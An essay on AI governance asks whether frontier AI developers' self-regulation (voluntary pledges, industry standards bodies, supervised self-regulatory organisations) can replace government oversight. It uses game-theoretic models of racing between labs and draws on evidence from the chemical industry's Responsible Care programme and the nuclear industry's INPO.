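# Industry self-regulation of AI, and whether it can substitute for government regulation

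## What is self-regulation, and what would it have to replace?

Under industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry, or a body they control, write the industry's rules, check that members follow them and punish those that do not. Advertisers, toy makers, stockbrokers and video-game publishers have all used some version of it. In artificial intelligence, the term covers arrangements ranging from a single company's published safety policy to proposals for a private body with legal powers. Whether self-regulation could replace a government regulator depends on what the regulator does and which form of self-regulation is used.

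Self-regulation here concerns the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026 and have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The question is pressing because AI is advancing faster than the law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report fears that AI will soon be able to train its own more powerful successors, by some guesses as early as the summer of 2027. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, in 2025, but the state is still deciding how to implement it, according to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. Congress has three serious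 bills before it. Any of them would have to get past a president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, and most of the toughest bill would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. For much of 2027, then, a good part of the oversight of frontier AI will probably have to come from private arrangements, whether or not they are adequate.

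Writers define self-regulation differently. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of consumer protection, defines it broadly as a group of firms agreeing to follow common rules or principles in how they do business. Joining is often voluntary, but the law may require it, and officials may help to write or enforce the rules. Mohanty, writing on AI governance in India, uses a much stricter definition, under which firms must be free to opt in, no court can enforce the rules, and a firm that breaks them risks its reputation or membership but never a legal penalty.

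The choice of definition affects how one reads the evidence. The OECD notes that in financial services, governments can make membership of a scheme a condition of an operating licence. Under the broad definition, such a scheme is self-regulation and its successes count in self-regulation's favour, whereas Mohanty's definition excludes it. This probably explains some of the disagreement about whether self-regulation works. The broad definition is more useful for a comparison because it covers the whole range of schemes.

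### From a company's own policy to a government agency

The loosest form of self-regulation is one firm's own policy. A shop that takes back unwanted goods for 60 days, when the law requires less, has set itself a rule that it can later drop. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all published principles for responsible AI, which Mohanty classes as internal guidance without outside oversight.

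Several firms can also make the same promise together. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, urged food companies to reconsider how they advertised to children. The companies responded with a joint pledge, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. AI companies have made many such pledges. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 2026) reports one of the newest, the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed after King Charles III invited the industry to a meeting in Scotland. These pledges are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make or, as a rule, to keep.

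An industry body's rules are somewhat firmer than a firm's own commitments, because someone other than the firm applies them. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which belongs to the games industry, sets the age ratings on American video games. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, expects it to be set up by early 2027, without government oversight. Such bodies have to take account of antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If rival developers agreed to hold back their models until each had passed a safety test, a court might treat the agreement as a safety measure or as a cartel.

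A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for its member firms and enforces them. A supervised SRO has legal powers, and a government agency can approve, change or overturn what it does. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to FINRA, an SRO that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. The fullest official description of the model is *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Under that recommendation, the private body does the daily work of regulating, while the agency keeps the power to enforce the law itself, to make the private body enforce its own rules, to review every rule and penalty, and to rewrite the rules if necessary. A law article of the same title opens with the question of why,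 if an industry needs regulating, government should hand the job back to the people it took it from. Its answer is that federal agencies use the technique successfully, though they have adopted it haphazardly.

Government can also license private firms to oversee companies. In Britain, private garages carry out the yearly roadworthiness test on cars, and a public agency authorises the garages and can withdraw that authorisation. A licensed private regulator would check companies under a similar arrangement. The closest equivalent in the bills before Congress is the "independent verification organisation", an outside body that would evaluate models so that government did not have to test them directly.

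At the opposite end of the range from pure self-regulation, a government agency regulates the industry directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, licenses products, inspects the firms that make them and acts against those that break the rules.

Any regulator on this range, including a public agency, can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. ACUS listed capture among the main risks even of supervised schemes, and advised against self-regulation altogether where institutional self-interest is too strong.

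### Why government review of a model is something else

Under a 2026 arrangement set out in an executive order on advanced AI, a developer may choose to give federal agencies limited access to a new model for a short time before its release, so that they can evaluate it for risks to national security and cybersecurity. This voluntary review resembles self-regulation but is distinct from it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues for distinguishing such review from accountability. Review lets government and industry exchange information and spot risks, while accountability also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to assess whether a company's conduct matches its commitments. The order does not set up a comprehensive regime or encourage an independent industry body.

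BBB National Programs runs self-regulatory schemes, including the children's food-advertising pledge, and stands to gain if AI companies decide they want one. But its distinction between voluntary review and self-regulation holds up. In a voluntary review, the company decides what to do about the agency's findings. In self-regulation, the rule is written beforehand, and usually a body other than the company judges whether the company has kept it. BBB National Programs is less convincing when it implies that an independent industry scheme would fill the gap. Its precedents are financial reporting, advertising, privacy and product safety. It credits their success to private mechanisms combined with legal oversight, so they are not evidence for what a private scheme can do alone.

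The reviews may be less voluntary in practice, because companies are reluctant to refuse a request from a government that can restrict their exports. On 12 June 2026 the government took export-control action over concerns about what Anthropic's latest models could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counts two episodes of "improvised regulation" that summer, one over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and one over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues go further, saying that a bill requiring approval before any release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

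### The six tasks of a regulator

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) divides the work of regulators such as the FDA into registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement. A finer division makes it easier to compare private bodies with public ones, because a private body may be good at one part of enforcement and very bad at another. This report therefore assesses each arrangement in the following sections on six tasks: setting rules, getting information, checking compliance, penalising breaches, binding unwilling firms, and answering to the public.

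**Setting rules.** For an AI model, somebody has to decide which dangers to test for, what result is too dangerous, and what the developer must then do. A legislature can put off these decisions by passing a vague law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of a law that requires developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Most people could agree to that wording, but nobody could tell from it whether a given model complied. Vague rules are a particular problem for private bodies, since ACUS found that delegation works only where the standards are clear and can be applied objectively. Frontier AI is some way from having such standards. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that models had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing their risks.

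**Getting information.** The developer holds the test results, incident logs and unreleased models, and a regulator knows only what it can get from the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) says a regulator might need powers to demand documents, investigate on site, require audits and make companies report serious accidents. The AI Security Institute now sees risks emerging during development, before there is a product to inspect, so a regulator that first examined each model at release would do so after some risks had already emerged.

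**Checking compliance.** Someone has to check whether the company follows the rules. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation does this. *From Principles to Rules* envisages outsiders both evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities and verifying the company's claims about its practices. Congress has not settled who should do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave evaluation to the verification organisations.

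**Penalising breaches.** Regulators usually punish breaches with fines. If a model is dangerous to release, a fine may come too late, and the penalty that matters is an order to delay or withdraw the model. All three bills would let government block a dangerous model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), written in April, finds that under the companies' voluntary commitments no body can impose consequences for poor performance or compel a laboratory to modify, delay or withdraw what it deploys. The export-control action in June suggests that the federal government can find a way to intervene when it is alarmed enough, but it relied on the state's powers rather than the commitments.

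**Binding unwilling firms.** A private body can expel a member, but expulsion does nothing about a company that never joined. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that it also can't reach people who run a model on their own machines or who modify an "open-weight" model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download. Companies that stay out can also free ride, benefiting from the public trust or the absence of legislation that other firms' restraint has produced. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among frontier laboratories does not bind even the laboratories that make it. The OECD observes that the more serious the potential harm to consumers, the more a scheme needs high coverage and compliance. An advertising code can still work if some firms cheat, but a code against models that could help to cause a catastrophe might fail if a single firm does.

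**Answering to the public.** People who never use a model may still bear its risks, yet they have no contract with the developer and no vote on its board. A public agency normally has to announce a proposed rule, hear objections and give reasons. ACUS wanted private bodies under agency supervision to follow much the same procedures, with a right of appeal to the agency and public access to records. Officials and executives negotiated the AI companies' 2023 White House commitments without similar procedures, public deliberation or a vote in Congress.

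### Substitute, supplement or precursor

People who favour self-regulation may want it to replace law, work alongside it or come before it, and an argument for one of these roles is not enough to justify the others.

Self-regulation that replaces public rules has to perform all six tasks, or some will go undone. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the surprise charges on mobile-phone accounts. The wireless industry rewrote its code to give customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold. But the commission tracked companies' progress on a public website and reserved the right to act if they did not comply. The industry's code therefore still depended on a government agency for some of the checking and for the threat of a penalty.

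Self-regulation is easier as a supplement to government regulation than as a substitute, because private bodies can do what they do well and leave the rest to the state. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, examines advertisements and recommends changes. If an advertiser will not follow a recommendation, the division can refer the case to the FTC. The OECD also sees self-regulation mainly as a complement to government policy, though its 23 case studies leave out areas where self-regulation has not been effective. Brookings similarly argues that the G7 governments should accept the AI industry's offer to develop standards, and should then make those standards enforceable.

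A precursor comes before the law and supplies material for it. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and by the OECD's account the Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory in 2012. A 36-year wait is long if the hazard is urgent. The AI Security Institute hopes that its current voluntary work with developers could likewise inform formal standards later. Mohanty instead holds that self-regulation is a complete approach in itself, not a stage on the way to binding rules. However, one of the purposes he lists is giving policymakers evidence of "regulatory gaps" for future intervention, which is what a precursor does. A precursor could restrain nobody for years and still prove useful, provided that legislators eventually use what they learn from it.

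## Why would competing AI companies restrain themselves, and why might they not?

Testing a model for three more months costs a company money and may lose it customers to a rival that releases sooner. If the rival tests for just as long, neither gains an advantage. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what the other does. Game theory studies such choices, and a game with two players and four outcomes is enough to show when restraint between competitors can last.

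### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast. The table gives their profits in made-up units, with A's profit first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns more by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and earn 3 each when they could have earned 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because if A thinks B will be careful with probability t, A expects to earn 5t + 1 by being careful and 5t + 3 by going fast, which is 2 more for any t.

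The result can change if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company is careful until the other cheats, then goes fast in every later round. A company that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in every later one. If a company gives each round w times the weight of the one before, care is stable when 3w/(1 − w) is at least 2, which means that w must be at least (8 − 6)/(8 − 3), or 0.4.

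The weight w reflects both a company's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A company that thought it 70 per cent likely that the current round would settle the race could put a weight of no more than 0.3 on the next one, which is too low to keep it from cheating. Secrecy raises the weight needed for restraint. If B takes two rounds to notice the cheating, A collects the extra 2 twice, and w has to be at least 0.63.

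A penalty can deter cheating even in a single round. If an industry body detects a breach with probability p and imposes a penalty F, the expected penalty pF has to be at least 2, the amount a company gains by going fast. A body that catches half of all breaches needs a penalty of 4, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty of 20.

### One company outside the agreement

Suppose B stays out of the agreement. B faces no penalty, so it goes fast and earns 8 while A, still careful, earns 1. A will probably not stay in a voluntary body for long, because it would earn 3 by resigning and speeding up. If the outsider is patient, A's threat to speed up in return might restrain it. But when the agreement has several members, they cannot speed up against the outsider alone, so retaliating also means giving up their restraint towards one another.

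A company that slows down alone may remove only part of the risk if its rivals keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on research into stronger models. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. When they race, they spend half their computing power on research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the best pace for the three jointly cuts the chance to 6 per cent but almost halts research. If only one laboratory adopts that pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the one under the common rule. An agreement with a single hold-out would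 presumably reduce the risk further, but the hold-out would then have a larger lead to gain.

Gan also explains the speed of the race. A racing laboratory will delay another month only if this cuts cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by at least 8.3 points. The three laboratories acting together would delay a month for a cut of 0.25 points. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the chance to win the prize before rivals do, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience. Gan took the starting risk of 75 per cent from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the laboratories still race, but the common rule gains 21 percentage points instead of 69.

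Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that as more firms enter the race, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. A company in this position can be sincere when it calls for regulation, since a rule for everyone removes the pressure that it cannot resist alone.

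Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about a single company's example. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, and if the prize is small enough, they speed up. Neither result helps a company whose commitment nobody believes, and a promise the company can withdraw next year is weak in this sense.

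### When a catastrophe would ruin everyone

The game in the table leaves out any disaster that would hurt both companies. Suppose each company expects to lose 3 from the risk of such a disaster whenever either of them goes fast. Two careful companies still earn 6 each. A company that goes fast alone now earns 5, the careful one loses 2, and two fast companies earn nothing. Each company now does best to be careful if the other is careful, but still does best to go fast if the other goes fast. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Trust now matters, because A does best to be careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

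*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, argues that the real race has this form. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe, mutual restraint is stable once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is only 10 per cent. Strictly speaking, an agreement to show restraint then needs no enforcement, only good evidence that the other side is keeping to it.

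This is an important correction to the usual pessimism, but it has limits. It applies only if the players see the danger in roughly the same way, and a developer that thinks the risk is negligible is still in a prisoner's dilemma. A company's own loss is also capped at everything it has. Its executives may weigh their own lives as well, which would favour restraint, though readers of the post pointed out that an executive who hopes AI will cure ageing might conclude the opposite.

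*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of how danger changes the incentives. In its model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of their top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the two values, either outcome can persist.

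In one example, the lower limit is 0.5, the upper limit is 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to go slowly together. But if its rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. Faster safety research lowers both limits because a company then gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy weakens the arrangement for the same reason as in the simple game. In the middle range of danger, each firm stays slow because it expects the other to start racing if it sees a breach. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them. The longer that gap, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds, and beyond a certain length the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by letting an outside evaluator such as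 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, follow their internal progress. If the danger is above the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace however long the delay, because each does best by going slowly when its rival always does. But when progress is hidden, the two firms can also stay in a race at any level of danger.

These results assume that firms calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using 338 participants in paired races. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but carried a growing chance of a setback. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor the participants' own attitudes to risk made a significant difference. In a later exploratory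 analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings fit the idea that one visible breach can set off others, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because the setback struck only the player who had taken the risk and the players were not running companies.

### Pledges, and companies that pledge and cheat

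An agreement need not cover everyone from the start. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether voluntary pledges could spread through an industry. In its evolutionary model, developers race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. Working safely costs money and takes longer, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

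Without pledges, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, developers are better off taking the risk when that probability is below a third. Above about 78 per cent, safe conduct spreads on its own. Between those two values, developers would do better if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Punishing every unsafe developer helps in this range, but it also suppresses worthwhile risk-taking when the danger is low.

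Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers in a pair make it, and only a developer that breaks its pledge can be punished, which slows it down. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge with partners that have also pledged, punish those that break it, and work unsafely against everyone else. At low risk, developers that openly refuse to pledge do best. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the developer being punished, developers that pledge and then break their word begin to appear.

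Real industry schemes have similar cheats. Customers and officials take membership of a respected body as a sign that a company is careful, so companies with poor records gain the most from joining. If the body cannot detect or expel weak members, such companies join to benefit from the other members' reputation. Membership then loses its value as a sign of care, and careful companies have less reason to pay for it.

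The model probably overstates how well pledges would work for frontier AI, for two reasons. First, a developer in the model can be safe with one partner and unsafe with another, whereas a real company trains its AI systems in competition with all its rivals at once. Second, the model counts only the racers' gains and losses, so when Han and his co-authors describe risk-taking as collectively preferable, they leave out everyone else a disaster might hurt.

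### What changes the payoffs in practice

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, identifies five conditions that favour cooperation. A company is more likely to cooperate if it expects others to, gains a lot if everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by cheating while others cooperate, and loses a lot if everyone cheats. These conditions correspond to the probability t and the four profits in the worked game. Pressure from customers, employees, courts and legislators can change any of them.

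Customers can encourage companies to be careful if they know which products are safe, because they will pay more for those products and leave a company after a failure. But Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI can judge safety, since even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. The effect of competition may also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several firms that compete to sell products built on it. In this model, competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the supplier may spend too little because it does not capture the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when other businesses build on their models.

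Staff have some power because they are hard to replace. According to Fudenberg and Koh, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 in favour of developing the means to slow the technology down. Staff can also resign over safety, though this removes a cautious person from the company. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues for a supervised SRO and sees the recent resignations over safety as a sign that competition is winning.

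Legal risk gives a company a financial reason to be careful, because a court can make it pay for damage it caused. This incentive weakens when the damage is spread thinly across many people or is hard to trace. It also fails when a catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay, because the company then has little financial reason to care how much worse the catastrophe gets.

An accident at one company may also damage the whole industry's reputation, as American nuclear operators concluded about their industry. If the public cannot tell one AI company from another, each has a reason to watch the rest. The strength of this effect in AI is uncertain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the influence of scandals and publicised failures on developers' incentives as an open question for modellers.

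The threat of legislation works similarly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) counts fear of costly regulation among the few profit motives for safety. But the threat has to be credible, and companies can lobby to make it less so. A company can also free ride, leaving others to protect the industry's reputation and prevent a burdensome law. Companies that share these consequences therefore have a reason to want a common rule, but less reason to follow it when nobody is checking.

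Some harms fall entirely on people outside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images that people make with AI without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. An agreement among developers does not correct this by itself. Even Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint value and leaves out losses to anyone else. Companies could therefore coordinate perfectly and still choose more risk than the public would accept.

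Askell and her co-authors ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, competition is compatible with safety when outside forces have already changed companies' incentives.

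### Expertise and speed

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies know the technology best. Thomas points out that information about training methods and safety tests is often secret, and that some of it is practical knowledge held by the people who do the work. Government pay and hiring rules make those people hard to recruit. This is a good argument for having companies help write technical rules, but a weaker one for letting them judge their own compliance, because a government can demand information and employ testers, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. Developers' judgement also needs checking because, as Askell and her co-authors warn, a company that is overconfident about its system will spend too little on making it safe.

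One argument for self-regulation is that law cannot keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has an interest in the matter, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is fair for legislatures, and an industry body can rewrite a test in weeks. But governments can act quickly, as the export-control action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed, and a legislature can let an agency update the details of a law.

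Companies can also abandon private rules quickly. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, citing competitors that were "blazing ahead". Rapid progress also makes private rules harder to sustain, which I think supporters of the speed argument underrate. Askell and her co-authors note that if AI develops very fast, the race becomes more like a single round than a repeated game, so companies have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Faster progress would therefore make a quick private rule-maker more useful, but it would also make members less likely to obey voluntarily.

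### Conflict of interest and democratic mandate

Companies that regulate themselves have an incentive to write lenient rules, and they may also write strict ones that keep out new competitors. Thomas replies that every kind of regulator risks capture by industry, and that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. A formal body with independent directors and public consultation would at least make some of that influence public. He also argues that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of complying with safety rules would deter few additional companies from entering the market.

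The reply is partly reasonable. Companies also want to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy them, so their interests overlap with the public's. But the overlap ends where extra safety would cost the industry more than it would save, and at that point someone with no stake in the profits has to be able to require it. Thomas's own safeguards depend on a government agency that can overrule the private body, so they do little when that body answers only to its members.

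The other objection is that nobody elected these companies. How much risk of disaster to accept is a political choice, and Thomas cites a finding that 80 per cent of American adults want government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Defenders of voluntary schemes can answer that a private code binds only the companies that agreed to it and leaves Congress free to pass something stricter. That answer works only while the code supplements the law, because if the code replaces the law, the companies that wrote it have set the level of risk for everyone. Thomas argues that a supervised SRO would meet the objection because it would be accountable to a government agency. Congress would also make membership compulsory, which would deal with the outsider in the worked game.

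## How has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Game theory predicts that a scheme without penalties will attract companies with poor records and do little to change their behaviour. Several industries have run schemes long enough to test this. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry. American law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare members of the industry's programme with companies that stayed out.

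### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The American chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required only "ongoing reduction" of waste, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress and reported it to the association each year. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

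King and Lenox published the first large test of Responsible Care, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Large, well-known firms were more likely to join the program, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their industry. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

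When King and Lenox ran a stricter test, which compares each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But the test could use only firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm.

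The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over a decade. After 1990, companies outside the trade association's Responsible Care programme began improving faster, while members continued at their old rate. Without that comparison, the association could easily have credited its programme with the industry's gains. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

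A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, it used factors that should influence a parent company's decision to join but not a particular plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of progress.

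The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants (a 69 per cent reduction). A simpler method, which matches similar plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66. Their presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reports that member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year, so the estimated benefit depends on correcting for the kind of company that joins. It also reports that the larger estimate is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards, and that the effect on fatal accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

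If both results are right, the likely explanation is that preventing accidents saves companies money. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and companies can often prevent them by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, usually requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the pollutants, so a company that cut them might gain nothing.

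### What outside certification added

The chemical industry took some of the criticism seriously. King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. From 2005 the association required every member to have independent auditors certify its management systems, with the first audits due by the end of 2007.

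Two studies compared members with non-members before and after this change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. A large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of these studies, though neither proves that certification had no effect.

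The reason may lie in what the auditors checked. In an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that a company needed a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that under an earlier, optional form of verification, reviewers would, for example, confirm that a company had a written plan for chemical spills during transport but not evaluate whether the plan worked. An AI auditor who confirmed that a developer had a safety policy, without testing the developer's models, would be doing a similar job.

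Timing may also have hidden some of the effect. By 2002, government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so certification had less to add than it would have had at the start. The association had also shown little willingness to expel members. In 1996 it began giving the names of slow members to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more. According to Nash, some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had never expelled one.

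King's view of the reforms is more positive than the findings of the certification studies. He cites research showing that members of Responsible Care were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste, and evidence that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had formed its new institution. That benefited the members, but together with the pollution results it suggests that a scheme can protect an industry's reputation without protecting the people who live near its plants.

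Officials also seem to have rewarded membership. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections, meaning those not triggered by a plant's recent conduct. A government that relaxes its checks on companies because they have joined a scheme needs to know that the scheme works, and the evidence on pollution suggested that this one did not. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that, since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent while their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent. It does not compare members with companies outside the programme, so its figures cannot settle whether the programme works.

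### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. Rees judges the scheme a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could end the whole industry.

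INPO sends a team of its own staff and experts from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team watches how people run the plant and presents its findings in person to the utility's chief executive. INPO also gathers the chief executives in a closed session once a year and shows them a ranking of the plants, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives who would not worry much about a written report may worry about ranking near the bottom.

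The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, can do more than embarrass plant operators. According to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take a problem to a company's board, press for a change of leadership and, in serious cases, pressure the company into a shutdown. A plant's rating also affects its insurance premiums. INPO gained this authority over time. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and it became stronger only after senior industry executives reviewed its work and gave it more power.

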